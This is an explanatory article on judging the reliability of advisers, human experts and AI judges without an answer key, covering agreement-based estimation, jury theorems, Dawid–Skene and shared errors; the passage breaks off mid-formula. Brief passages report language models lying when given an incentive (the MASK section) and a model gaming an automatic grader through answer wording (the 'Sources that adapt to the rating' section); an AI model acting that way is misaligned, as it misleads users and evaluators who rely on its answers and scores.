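# Judging which agents to trust without known answers, and checking their reliability afterwards

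## What it means to rate a source without an answer key

People and computer programs often rely on several advisers without knowing which of them is usually right. A juror hears two expert witnesses contradict each other. A software company asks several language models whether generated text is correct, because human readers would cost too much. With an answer key, anyone could rate the advisers by counting their correct answers. Without one, whoever relies on them has to judge them by how often they agree with each other, whether they contradict themselves, how sure they sound, and how their claims turn out later. Statisticians call a verified answer a "label", so an estimate of reliability that uses no known answers and no known reliability ratings is a *label-free estimate*.

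Take three agents, A, B and C, who each mark the same 100 claims true or false. Nobody holds the answers. An all-knowing observer, if there were one, would see that 60 of the claims are true and 40 are false, and would score the agents like this:

| Agent | True claims marked true (of 60) | False claims marked false (of 40) | Right in total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| B | 36 | 34 | 70 |
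| C | 42 | 28 | 70 |

The person who relies on the agents sees none of these scores, only 300 marks.

### Reliability, honesty and confidence

A *source* is any agent that supplies answers, such as a person, a program, a language model or an AI agent. *Ground truth* means the correct answers, whether or not anyone has them. *Reliability* is how often a source is right on a stated kind of question, so A, B and C each have a reliability of 70% on this set of claims.

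Researchers nearly always substitute something else for ground truth. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) openly treats human evaluation as the truth and assumes that the humans have settled their disagreements. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the human labels contain mistakes, the resulting score measures agreement with the annotator rather than correctness. Sometimes a language model supplies the reference answers. In *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 derive the correct answers from written passages, with human checks on samples, and DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the nine systems they rated.

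What a score means also depends on the kind of question asked. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested two AI systems on whether a given document supports a given claim. A true claim that is missing from the document counts as unsupported, so a high score on this task is not evidence that a system can tell true claims from false ones in general.

Honesty differs from reliability. A source is honest when its statements match its beliefs, and accurate when its beliefs match the truth. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests this distinction in language models. It asked each model about a fact several times in neutral terms to establish its consistent answer, and separately put the model in a situation that gave it a reason to state something else. A statement that contradicted the consistent answer counted as a lie. Across 27 models,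 those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (a correlation of −0.60). *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports scores of 86% for accuracy and 69% for honesty for one model of that period, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have replaced all of these, but the distinction still applies. If A marks a false claim true by mistake and B does so knowing it is false, their marks alone don't show the difference.

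Confidence is how sure a source says it is. Suppose A says it is 95% sure of every answer, C says it is 70% sure of every answer, and both are right 70 times in 100. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, so C is better calibrated than A but no more reliable. C's calibration doesn't help anyone find its 30 mistakes, because C gives the same number for right and wrong answers. A system built by Do Rosario and Atef had a milder form of this problem. It gave a probability with each verdict, and those probabilities separated supported claims from unsupported ones better than they separated the system's correct verdicts from its errors.

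### What a single accuracy figure hides

A, B and C are each right 70% of the time, but for most purposes they aren't interchangeable. A marks 24 of the 40 false claims (60%) as true and rejects 6 true claims. B marks only 6 of the false claims (15%) as true, but it rejects 24 true ones. B is therefore the better choice for keeping false claims out of a reference work.

Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of true and false claims. If the agents kept the same habits on a new batch of 20 true and 80 false claims, A would get 50 right, B 80 and C 70. Statisticians therefore use two rates. Sensitivity is the share of true claims that a source accepts, and specificity is the share of false claims that it rejects.

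Do Rosario and Atef tested Jev, a cheap commercial verifier, and GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive language model, on 495 claims. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was nearly the same, at 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for Astra. But Jev approved 46 of the 198 unsupported claims, while Astra approved 28.

The gap can be far wider. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 language models judge feedback on school students' faulty Python programs. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, these missed rejections barely lowered overall accuracy. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right about 91% of the time, while one that approved everything would be right 92.5% of the time. Some graders are too strict instead.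 *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automatic graders, cites one that passed 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

Ordinary factual questions show the same imbalance. Liu and colleagues tested search engines, language models and AI-written search summaries on 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese search logs. All nine systems were right on 73% to 79% of the questions they answered definitely. But the language models scored above 77% when the correct answer was yes and below 65% when it was no. The correct answer was yes for about 69% of the questions, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored not far below the nine systems.

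Liu and colleagues' results also depend on whether refusals count as errors. Qwen-Max was the most accurate of the nine models on the questions it answered, but it answered only 42.7% of the full set. When they counted refusals as errors, it dropped to last place.

An average score can also hide differences between subjects. *Know2Guess* (2026) scored the model Qwen3.5 at 0.72 on commonsense questions and 0.25 on medicine, using a measure that also accounts for whether a model declines when it should. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 6,000 questions in six fields and found that models from three different companies led in different fields. It also tracked a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model fails to get right where it gives a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. In the live results of Artificial Analysis' *All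 evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, while Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate. Which of them is "more reliable" depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### Which answer is right, and which source is usually right

These two questions are easy to confuse. Suppose A marks claim 17 true while B and C mark it false. Someone who knew the figures in the table above would lean towards false, and if the agents' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that the claim is false is about 69%. A, the agent most prone to accepting falsehoods, still has about a 31% chance of being right. A correct answer on one claim also shows little about the source, since a coin flip would be right half the time.

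A majority vote picks an answer to each claim without rating the voters. The classic argument for voting is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two conditions. The voters must be independent, meaning that whether one voter is right does not change the probability that another is. They must also be competent, meaning that each has the same probability of being right and that this probability exceeds one half. If both conditions hold, the probability that the majority is right increases with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty.

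If three independent sources are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any one source. When each source is right only 30% of the time, taking the majority lowers accuracy to 21.6%.

Later versions of the theorem replace plain independence with *conditional independence*, which means that once the correct answer is fixed, one source's mistakes don't help predict another's. Suppose a claim is false and agent A has a 60% chance of getting it wrong. A and B are conditionally independent if A's chance of error is still 60% after we learn that B got it wrong, but not if it rises to 90%, perhaps because both agents read the same faulty web page. Keeping the agents apart doesn't guarantee conditional independence,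 because shared evidence and shared training can still lead them to the same mistake. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that independence often fails among AI judges.

The conditional version of the theorem also requires more competence, because each source must be right more than half the time on true claims and, separately, on false ones. A is right on only 40% of false claims. If three sources had A's accuracy rates and erred independently, their majority would be right on 35.2% of false claims, which is worse than A alone, even though each source would still be 70% reliable on the original mix.

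The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a deeper difficulty, a tension between the two conditions. Independence becomes plausible only after one holds fixed all common influences on the sources, including the evidence they share. But shared evidence is sometimes misleading, and then most sources will be wrong.

Knowing how accurate each source is can also work better than taking a majority vote. On the batch of 20 true and 80 false claims, a majority vote of A, B and C would be right about 76% of the time if their mistakes were conditionally independent, while B alone would be right 80% of the time. But the theorem takes the sources' competence as given, so it can't be used to find out that B is the one to follow. Under further assumptions, statisticians can sometimes estimate the sources' accuracy from patterns of agreement among them.

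### The novice and the two experts

Philosophers have studied this problem with human experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts over the other without becoming an expert. The layperson, or novice, has no opinion on the subject against which to check the experts' answers. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply, calls it extremely unpromising for novices to try to settle the disputed question themselves, because the experts have a large advantage from their training. Goldman instead lists five kinds of evidence about the experts.

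The experts' arguments come first. A novice can seldom check the premises, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman accepts this as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise. He puts much less weight on quick, smooth delivery, since a witness can be coached to speak that way without having the knowledge. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanor is an especially poor guide wherever people pay well for it. A program's stated confidence raises the same worry.

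Agreement from other experts is harder to use than it looks. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word. The same goes for a less slavish follower who adopts the guru's opinion 80% of the time, so long as that figure is the same for the guru's true and false opinions. For a second expert Y to add weight to a first expert X who accepts a claim H, the novice needs grounds to believe that

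P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H is true) > P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H is false).

Y must have some ability to catch X's mistakes. Y might have run a separate experiment, or examined X's reasons and tried to defeat them. Goldman's next category is appraisals by third parties, including degrees and professional credentials. He treats them as a form of agreement too, since examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners themselves believe.

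Interests and biases are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The researchers may not have been lying, since interests can also distort sincere opinions.

A *check after the fact* compares an answer with the truth once it is known, and a source's *track record* is the list of its past answers that have been checked this way. Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, and he explains how someone with no expertise could verify one. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. Goldman concedes that novices will only occasionally have a track record available, since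 a juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to compile the witnesses' histories.

Goldman's list, which he does not present as complete, leaves out consistency, a test that suits the novice well. Someone with no idea whether a claim is true can still see that A marked both the claim and its exact denial true, and so made at least one mistake. If the source is a program, it is also easy to ask the same question again in other words and measure *self-consistency*, how often the source gives the same answer.

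### Sources that adapt to the rating

In the example, A has a fixed weakness for false claims and would make the same mistakes whether or not anyone kept score. Other sources change their answers in response to the scoring. If the user starts paying each agent for agreeing with the other two, C has a reason to stop examining the claims and start guessing what A and B will mark. The agents would then agree more often, but their agreement would be weaker evidence.

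A source can adapt in this way without intending to deceive. Jackson and colleagues argue that most benchmarks for language models reward guessing over admitting ignorance, and that this reinforces overconfidence when developers train models further. *Checking the Checkers* describes a model that learned from an automatic grader's scores. Part of its improvement came from the wording of its answers and disappeared once researchers rephrased them. Jackson and colleagues change the incentive to guess by subtracting wrong answers from right ones and giving nothing for declining, which removes the reward for wild guessing. A model that declined every question would then score zero, which, as they acknowledge, would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

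## Agreement between sources as evidence of accuracy

If sources answer the same way whether or not anyone scores them, their answers contain a lot of information about their accuracy. Two sources' *agreement rate* is the share of questions on which they give the same answer. Two people who judged a long list of true-or-false claims by flipping coins would agree on about half of them, while two people who knew every answer would agree on all of them. With three sources, a few lines of algebra can turn agreement rates into accuracies.

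### Three sources and no answers

The algebra is simplest when half the claims are true, each source is as accurate on true claims as on false ones, and the sources' mistakes are conditionally independent. The agents who marked the 100 claims don't meet these conditions, because two of them erred much more on one kind of claim, true or false, than on the other. So let A, B and C now stand for three new sources, which are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The person who relies on them doesn't know these figures.

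Two sources agree on a true-or-false claim when both are right or both are wrong. For A and B this happens with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The general formula is tidier on a different scale, b = 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 1 for a perfect source, 0 for a coin flip and −1 for a source that is always wrong. On that scale,

agreement rate = (1 + b₁b₂) / 2.

A has a b of 0.8, B has 0.6 and C has 0.4, which gives these agreement rates:

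| Pair | Product of the two b values | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| A and C | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| B and C | 0.24 | 0.62 |

Someone without the answers can work through this table from right to left. They count how often each pair agrees, double the rate and subtract 1, and so get the three products. To isolate A, they multiply the two products that involve A and divide by the one that doesn't, so that B and C cancel out:

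b_A² = (b_A b_B × b_A b_C) / (b_B b_C) = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64.

So b_A is 0.8, and A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C.

In practice, agreement rates are estimated from a limited number of questions, and the formula's division magnifies the errors in those estimates. With 100 claims, the observed rate for B and C would typically differ from the true 62% by about five points. If the observed rate were 67% and the other two rates were exact, A's estimated accuracy would drop to 84%. If it were 57%, the formula would put A's accuracy at 102%, which is impossible. With 10,000 claims, the typical error is half a point, which keeps A's estimated accuracy within about a point of 90%. Weak sources also cause problems. For example, if C guessed at random, its b would be zero and the formula for A would divide by zero.

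### Why two sources are too few, and the mirror image

Suppose C drops out. A and B still agree on 74% of the claims, but this shows only that their b values multiply to 0.48. Their accuracies could be 90% and 80%, 100% and 74%, or about 85% each. Asking more questions would make the 74% estimate more precise but would not help distinguish between these possibilities.

Another ambiguity remains however many sources there are, because the square root of 0.64 can be −0.8 as well as 0.8. If A, B and C were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, their b values would be −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4, but the products and every agreement rate would be the same. The ambiguity comes from the data, since reversing every entry in the missing answer key would turn good sources into bad ones without changing any of their answers.

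To choose between the two solutions, the user has to assume something about accuracy from outside the data, but the assumption can be weak. Here all three products are positive, so the three b values have the same sign, and it is enough to know that any one of the sources does better than chance. For larger groups, *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) assumes that more than half of the sources do better than chance. If the assumption is false, the ranking is reversed, and the source that is wrong most often comes first.

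### Sources that err more on one side

A source's accuracy can differ between true and false claims, as it did for two of the three agents who marked the 100 claims. One was lenient (right on 90% of true claims but only 40% of false ones), one was strict (60% and 85%), and one was even-handed (70% on both). If their mistakes were conditionally independent, the lenient and strict agents would agree on 52% of claims in the long run, and each would agree with the even-handed agent on 58%. From these rates, the simple formula estimates an accuracy of 60% for the lenient and strict agents and 90% for the even-handed one, although all three are right 70% of the time. The even-handed agent appears far more accurate because its leniency falls between theirs, so it disagrees with each of them less than they disagree with each other.

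A better model has two unknowns for each source, its sensitivity and its specificity, and one more for the share of claims that are true. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988), a review of medical methods, compares the number of unknowns with the amount of data. If three sources each mark a claim true or false, there are eight possible patterns. Their frequencies must add up to 100%, so only seven can vary freely.

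| Number of sources | Unknowns | Free numbers in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

Three sources are again the minimum. With only three, the model's seven unknowns can fit almost any seven numbers, so a good fit is no evidence that the sources err independently. With four or more, there are more numbers than unknowns, and statisticians can use the extra numbers to test the model.

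In Walter and Irwig's example, three experienced radiologists independently examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. All three saw no thickening in 1,513 men and thickening in 34, and they disagreed about the other 145. From these counts alone, Walter and Irwig estimated that 5.4% of the men had the condition and that the radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of the cases. If they had treated the majority opinion as the truth, the estimated miss rates would have been about ten points lower, at 15%, 25% and 16%.

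These estimates are rough. Only an estimated 90 or so of the men had thickening, and the standard errors of the miss rates range from 11 to 17 percentage points. The second reader has the highest estimated rates of both misses and false alarms, but Walter and Irwig warn that the same figures could arise if the first and third readers tended to make the same mistakes.

### Two tests in two populations

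Often there are only two sources. Hui and Walter (1980) showed in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* that two can be enough if both tests are given to two groups of people and the disease is more common in one group. Each group supplies three free numbers, for a total of six, which equals the number of unknowns: two error rates for each test and the share of people with the disease in each group. This holds only if each test has the same error rates in both groups.

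A second group helps because the two groups can reveal different errors. Where almost nobody has the disease, nearly every positive result is a false alarm, so the share of positive results is close to the test's false alarm rate. Where almost everybody has it, the negative results are mostly misses, so their share is close to the miss rate. Hui and Walter's equations extend this reasoning to less extreme groups.

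Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. The tests gave different results for 13 of 555 people from a school district in the southern United States, and for 68 of 1,322 people in a study at the Missouri State Sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the school group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had the disease. The estimated miss rates were 3.4% for Mantoux and 3.1% for Tine, and the estimated false alarm rates were 0.7% for Mantoux and 1.6% for Tine.

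Unusually, these estimates could be checked. In the sanatorium study, 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture also took both tests. Mantoux missed 3.0% of them and Tine missed 3.3%, which is close to the estimates and well within the margins of error. But this check covers only misses, not false alarms, and the patients came from the same study that supplied the second group.

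The assumptions are open to doubt. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independent errors for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both tests in their example look for a reaction in the skin of the arm. They also suggested that men and women, or different age groups, could serve as the two populations. But Walter and Irwig later pointed out that the error rates of breast screening may depend on a woman's age, because breast tissue changes. Here too, every solution has a mirror image in which the sick and the healthy are swapped, and the analyst has to discard one of the two.

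Statisticians have since applied the method to classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (Evans, 2022) covers the case where a classifier may have become less accurate since its last test and there are no new labels to check it against. Running it and a second classifier on one batch of data gives three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns, so the analyst must add outside knowledge, such as each classifier's accuracy on its old test data. A second batch with a different mix of positives and negatives makes this knowledge much less important. Evans advises choosing two classifiers that work on different principles, so that they don't fail for the same reasons.

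Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, apply the equations to data that keep arriving. If there is no natural second population, they split the data into clusters of similar items and treat the clusters as populations. But one cluster may well be easier to classify than another, and then a classifier's error rates differ between them. Their formulas also contain a square root and give no estimate when the quantity under it is zero or negative.

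### Many sources at once

A user with 30 sources has 435 pairs to compare, and each source belongs to 406 different trios, which would all give slightly different estimates of its accuracy. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, found a way to use all the pairs together. They also dealt with lenient and strict sources by replacing the agreement rate with the covariance, which takes into account how often each source says "true" in general. To compute it, write +1 for each "true" and −1 for each "false". The covariance of two sources is then the average product of their answers minus the product of their average answers. If the sources' errors are conditionally independent,

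covariance = (2π₁ − 1) × (2π₂ − 1) × (1 − m²),

where π₁ and π₂ are the two sources' balanced accuracies and m is the share of true claims minus the share of false ones.

As in the simpler formula, each covariance is the product of one number for each source, apart from a factor common to all pairs, so the method of multiplying two covariances and dividing by the third still works. It gives 0.29, 0.44 and 0.39 for the lenient, strict and even-handed agents, which matches the order of their balanced accuracies (65%, 72.5% and 70%).

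A table built from such products has rank one. Its leading eigenvector is the list of numbers, one for each source, whose products reproduce the table, and sorting that list ranks the sources. The diagonal needs separate treatment because a source's covariance with itself doesn't follow the rule. These methods are called "spectral" because a table's set of eigenvalues is called its spectrum. Reversing every sign in the list leaves the products unchanged, so the user again has to assume that most sources beat chance.

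In a simulation, Parisi and colleagues gave 600 questions to 100 artificial sources whose balanced accuracies were spread evenly between 30% and 80%. The estimated ranking put the best source first in at least 80% of runs and in the top five in more than 99%. Even with a complete answer key, 600 questions would not always be enough to identify the best of 100 sources.

A ranking doesn't show how good the top source is. Jaffe and colleagues estimate this by examining sources in threes as well as in pairs. The covariance of three sources depends on m differently from the covariance of two, so comparing them reveals the share of true claims. They use that share and how often each source says "true" to calculate every source's sensitivity and specificity. If the lenient, strict and even-handed agents erred independently and marked an unlimited number of similar claims, these formulas would recover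 the 60–40 mix and all six error rates, which is everything the all-knowing observer could see. With a finite number of claims, the estimation error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of that number, so halving the error takes four times as many claims.

Questions with more than two possible answers are harder. Jaffe and colleagues treat each answer as a separate yes-or-no question, "this one or any other", to estimate how often each source chooses that answer when it is the correct one. They also prove that, in general, pairwise comparisons of this kind can't determine which wrong answers a source gives instead.

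Jaffe and colleagues also tested their method on real data. In one dataset, ten programs, each trained on 200 examples, classified 19,000 recordings as gamma rays or background noise. Jaffe and colleagues estimated the programs' error rates without using the answers, then weighted their votes accordingly. The weighted vote was clearly more accurate than a majority vote. It also beat the simpler weighting of Parisi and colleagues in all 30 repetitions, by about two percentage points on average.

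### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

The most common approach, which predates the spectral methods, works by repeated guessing. Dawid and Skene (1979) used it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate how often the people who fill in medical records make mistakes when nobody can look up the patient's true condition. In their data, which Walter and Irwig describe, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale.

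With an answer key, the anaesthetists' error rates would be a matter of counting. With known error rates, anyone could work out the most probable answer for each patient. Dawid and Skene had neither, so they started from a guess and went back and forth. For true-or-false claims, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Take the majority's answer to each claim as a provisional answer key.
2. Score every source against this key, to estimate how often it accepts true claims and rejects false ones.
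3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to the sources that scored well. Each claim now gets a probability of being true instead of a flat verdict.
4. Score the sources against these probabilities, and keep repeating steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

The weights in step 3 are the logarithms of each source's odds of being right. A source that is right 90% of the time has odds of nine to one. Odds from independent sources multiply, so their logarithms add, and each source's vote gets a weight of ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)). For A, B and C, with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, the weights are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85.

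If A calls a claim false while B and C call it true, the chance that B and C are right is only 51%. If C were right 69% of the time instead of 70%, A's answer would be the more probable one. A small error in the estimated accuracies can therefore change which answer is chosen in a close case, although neither answer is then much more probable than the other.

When a source is lenient or strict, its "true" and "false" answers need separate weights. For example, if a lenient agent accepts 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, its "true" is weak evidence, with a weight of ln(0.9/0.6), or 0.41. The same agent rejects 40% of false claims but only 10% of true ones, so its "false" has a weight of ln(0.4/0.1), or 1.39, which is more than three times as large.

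With enough claims for chance to even out, the first scoring gives A, B and C 89%, 85% and 77%. B and C score too high because their own votes helped to make the key. One round of reweighting changes the scores to 88%, 82% and 72%, and further rounds move them slowly towards the true 90%, 80% and 70%. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure". Walter and Irwig's estimates for the three radiologists settled after three rounds from a similar starting point.

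The number of unknowns grows quickly with the number of possible answers. On a four-point scale each rater has 12 error rates, so the five anaesthetists had 60 in total. Walter and Irwig warn that such estimates are likely to be very unstable except in very large samples. One remedy is to add what the user already knows. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which describes the R package rater, mentions information about the quality of the raters or about especially common mistakes. Adding this information does not remove the need for conditional independence, which language models that judge text often lack.

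### Conflicting claims on the web

Computer scientists use the same back-and-forth, which they call "truth discovery", to resolve contradictions between websites. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a search for the height of Mount Everest, which returned 29,035 feet, 29,002 feet and 29,029 feet. The first figure was the most frequent, but Li and colleagues take the last one, from Wikipedia, as correct. A truth discovery program gives every website a weight, picks the best-supported value for each fact, raises the weights of the sites that supplied those values, and repeats.

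Web data bring practical problems that the anaesthetists' ratings didn't. A program has to recognize that "29,029 feet" and "8848 meters" are the same claim before it can count agreement. One source may also give several answers to one question, perhaps because somebody edited the page. Removing undisputed facts has improved results in at least one study, but it also changes the estimated reliability of the sources, so Li and colleagues advise doing this carefully.

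The methods differ in how they distribute credit between sources and claims. In the method called Investment, each source divides its weight equally among its claims. A claim's score is the sum of its supporters' contributions, raised to the power of 1.2, so the score grows faster than the support. Each claim's score is then divided among its supporters in proportion to their contributions, and the total a source receives becomes its weight in the next round.

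Li and colleagues illustrate the principle with three sources that list the birthplaces of six politicians:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

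In Li and colleagues' example, majority voting gets Obama's birthplace wrong and has to choose at random for Gandhi's. Truth discovery gets both right because it gives Source 2 the highest weight, so that source's lone vote for Hawaii outweighs the other two votes.

But the table alone can't produce this result. Sources 2 and 3 agree with each other three times, and each agrees with Source 1 once. Source 2 is alone in its answer on Obama, Source 3 is alone on Washington, and all three differ on Gandhi. Without the correct answers, the pattern of agreement is the same for Sources 2 and 3, so a method that starts them with equal weights and uses only the table can't favor Source 2. The preference must come from the starting weights or from what the sources wrote about other facts.

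### How the starting guess can decide the outcome

Li and colleagues' general procedure begins with a set of starting weights, and the birthplace table shows how much the result can depend on them. If all three sources start with equal weights, each can then be weighted by the share of its answers that match the majority. Gandhi is left out because there is no majority. Source 1 scores 2 out of 5, and Sources 2 and 3 each score 4 out of 5, with Source 2 losing its point for correctly answering Hawaii. Kenya then has a weight of 0.4 + 0.8, against 0.8 for Hawaii, so it wins again in the next round and in every round after that.

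Trusting a single source at the start has an even stronger effect. If the Dawid–Skene procedure starts by treating A's answers as certain, A scores 100%, and B and C score 74% and 66%, their agreement rates with A. A's weight is then infinite, so the next round returns A's answers. Starting from C would make C appear perfect in the same way. Walter and Irwig mention a familiar version, the temptation to assume that a senior clinician's diagnosis is always right.

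Starting from the majority's answers is usually safer, but not when the majority is mostly wrong. If A, B and C were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, the provisional key would be wrong on about 90% of the claims. A would agree with that key on 89% of the claims, and later rounds would lead to estimates that reverse each source's true accuracy, so A would appear to be right 90% of the time.

Each round of the Dawid–Skene procedure improves the fit between the estimates and the data, or leaves it unchanged, but the procedure can stop at estimates that no small change would improve, even though very different estimates would fit better. Parisi and colleagues saw this happen in simulations in which 33 of the 100 sources were aiming at a set of answers unrelated to the truth. The procedure sometimes settled on estimates with low accuracy when it started from the majority vote, but it was far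 more dependable when it started from estimates based on the spectral ranking.

They found a similar pattern with 33 machine-learning programs on 17 real datasets. Where the programs' errors were roughly independent, the choice of starting point made little difference. In some other datasets the typical program barely beat chance, and in three of these the majority start led to poor results that the spectral start avoided. The spectral start's median accuracy was at least as high as the majority start's on all 17 datasets. A cautious user could run the procedure from several starting points and check whether it reaches the same result each time.

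### Does similarity to others predict accuracy in practice?

The simplest way to use agreement needs neither algebra nor repeated rounds. It ranks each source by its average agreement with all the others. For A, B and C those averages are 70%, 68% and 64%, which is the right order. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, proved when this works. If N people answer yes-or-no questions independently, the expected difference between two people's average agreement is

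(difference in their accuracy) × (N − 2)/(N − 1) × (2 × average accuracy of everyone else − 1).

The more accurate person therefore agrees more with the group as long as the rest of the group is right more than half the time. If the rest are usually wrong, the order reverses. Short lists of questions are risky because a large difference in accuracy can produce only a small difference in agreement. A is ten points more accurate than B, but their average agreement with the group differs by only two points.

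Kurvers and colleagues then tested the idea on four existing datasets of human judgments for which the correct answers were known. They used those answers only to measure accuracy, not to calculate similarity.

| Task | People | Questions for each person | Rank correlation of similarity and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding breast cancer in mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Finding melanoma in images of skin | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
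| Forecasting geopolitical events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Naming the larger of two US cities | 99 students | 1,000 | 0.84 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that ranking people by similarity gives exactly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, and 0 would mean no relation. Three of the four correlations are very strong, and the fourth, for mammograms, is still useful. The mammogram result may be weaker partly because only 27 of the 155 women had cancer. Average agreement therefore depends mostly on how the radiologists judged healthy women, whereas Kurvers and colleagues gave both groups equal weight when measuring accuracy. This can't fully explain the weaker result, because the skin images were similarly imbalanced, with 27 melanomas among 108.

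Kurvers and colleagues tested whether similarity could identify good judges in advance by ranking people on it in one set of cases and measuring their accuracy on another. About 20 to 30 decisions were enough to identify high and low performers reliably, and the approach worked even in pools of three people. Groups of three whose members agreed more with each other also reached better majority decisions, because the most accurate people resembled one another, while the least accurate went wrong in many different ways. This is a little surprising, given the common advice to build diverse teams.

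In all four collections, people performed well above chance on average and their decisions were only moderately correlated, so conditions were fairly favorable. In simulations, Kurvers and colleagues found that moderate correlation weakened the link between similarity and accuracy but did not remove it. They also note that the link can break down if decisions are much more strongly correlated in some subgroups of people, or for some kinds of cases, than in others.

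Even in these collections, the link between similarity and accuracy depended on the case. Kurvers and colleagues found that people who resembled the others were more accurate on "kind" cases, where most people were right, but that this relationship disappeared on "wicked" cases, where most were wrong. Choosing people by similarity therefore found those who were right more often overall, but not those who were right when most of the others were wrong.

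## When sources share the same mistakes

The three-source formula fails badly when two of the sources make the same mistakes. Let A be right 90% of the time, as before, but let B and C be copies of each other, both right 70% of the time. Each copy agrees with A on 66% of the claims, and the copies agree with each other on all of them. Doubling these rates and subtracting 1 gives products of 0.32, 0.32 and 1, so

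b_A² = (0.32 × 0.32) / 1 = 0.1024 and b_B² = (0.32 × 1) / 0.32 = 1.

This gives b = 0.32 for A and b = 1 for both B and C. The formula estimates accuracy at 66% for A and 100% for B and C, the two copies.

The user can't detect the error from the agreement rates. If B and C really were perfect and A were right 66% of the time, all three rates would be the same as they are now, so collecting more claims wouldn't help. A majority vote goes wrong too, though less badly. B and C outvote A whenever A disagrees with them, so the majority is right only 70% of the time.

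Much less copying is enough to spoil the ranking. Suppose C copies B on a random half of the claims, judges the rest independently, and is 70% accurate on both halves. B and C then agree on 79% of claims, and the formula estimates accuracy at 71% for A and 88% for B and C. If C copies B on about one claim in five, the formula rates all three sources as equally accurate, at 78%, and with any more copying it ranks A last.

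Sources that share evidence or training can make the same mistakes without copying each other. A *shared error* is a mistake that two or more sources make on the same question more often than they would by chance.

### How often two sources accept the same false claim

*False agreement* means that two sources accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how common it is from the share of false claims that each source accepts (p₁ and p₂) and the correlation between the two sources' errors (ρ).

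If the errors were independent, both sources would accept a share p₁p₂ of the false claims. The covariance of the errors is the actual share minus p₁p₂, and the correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

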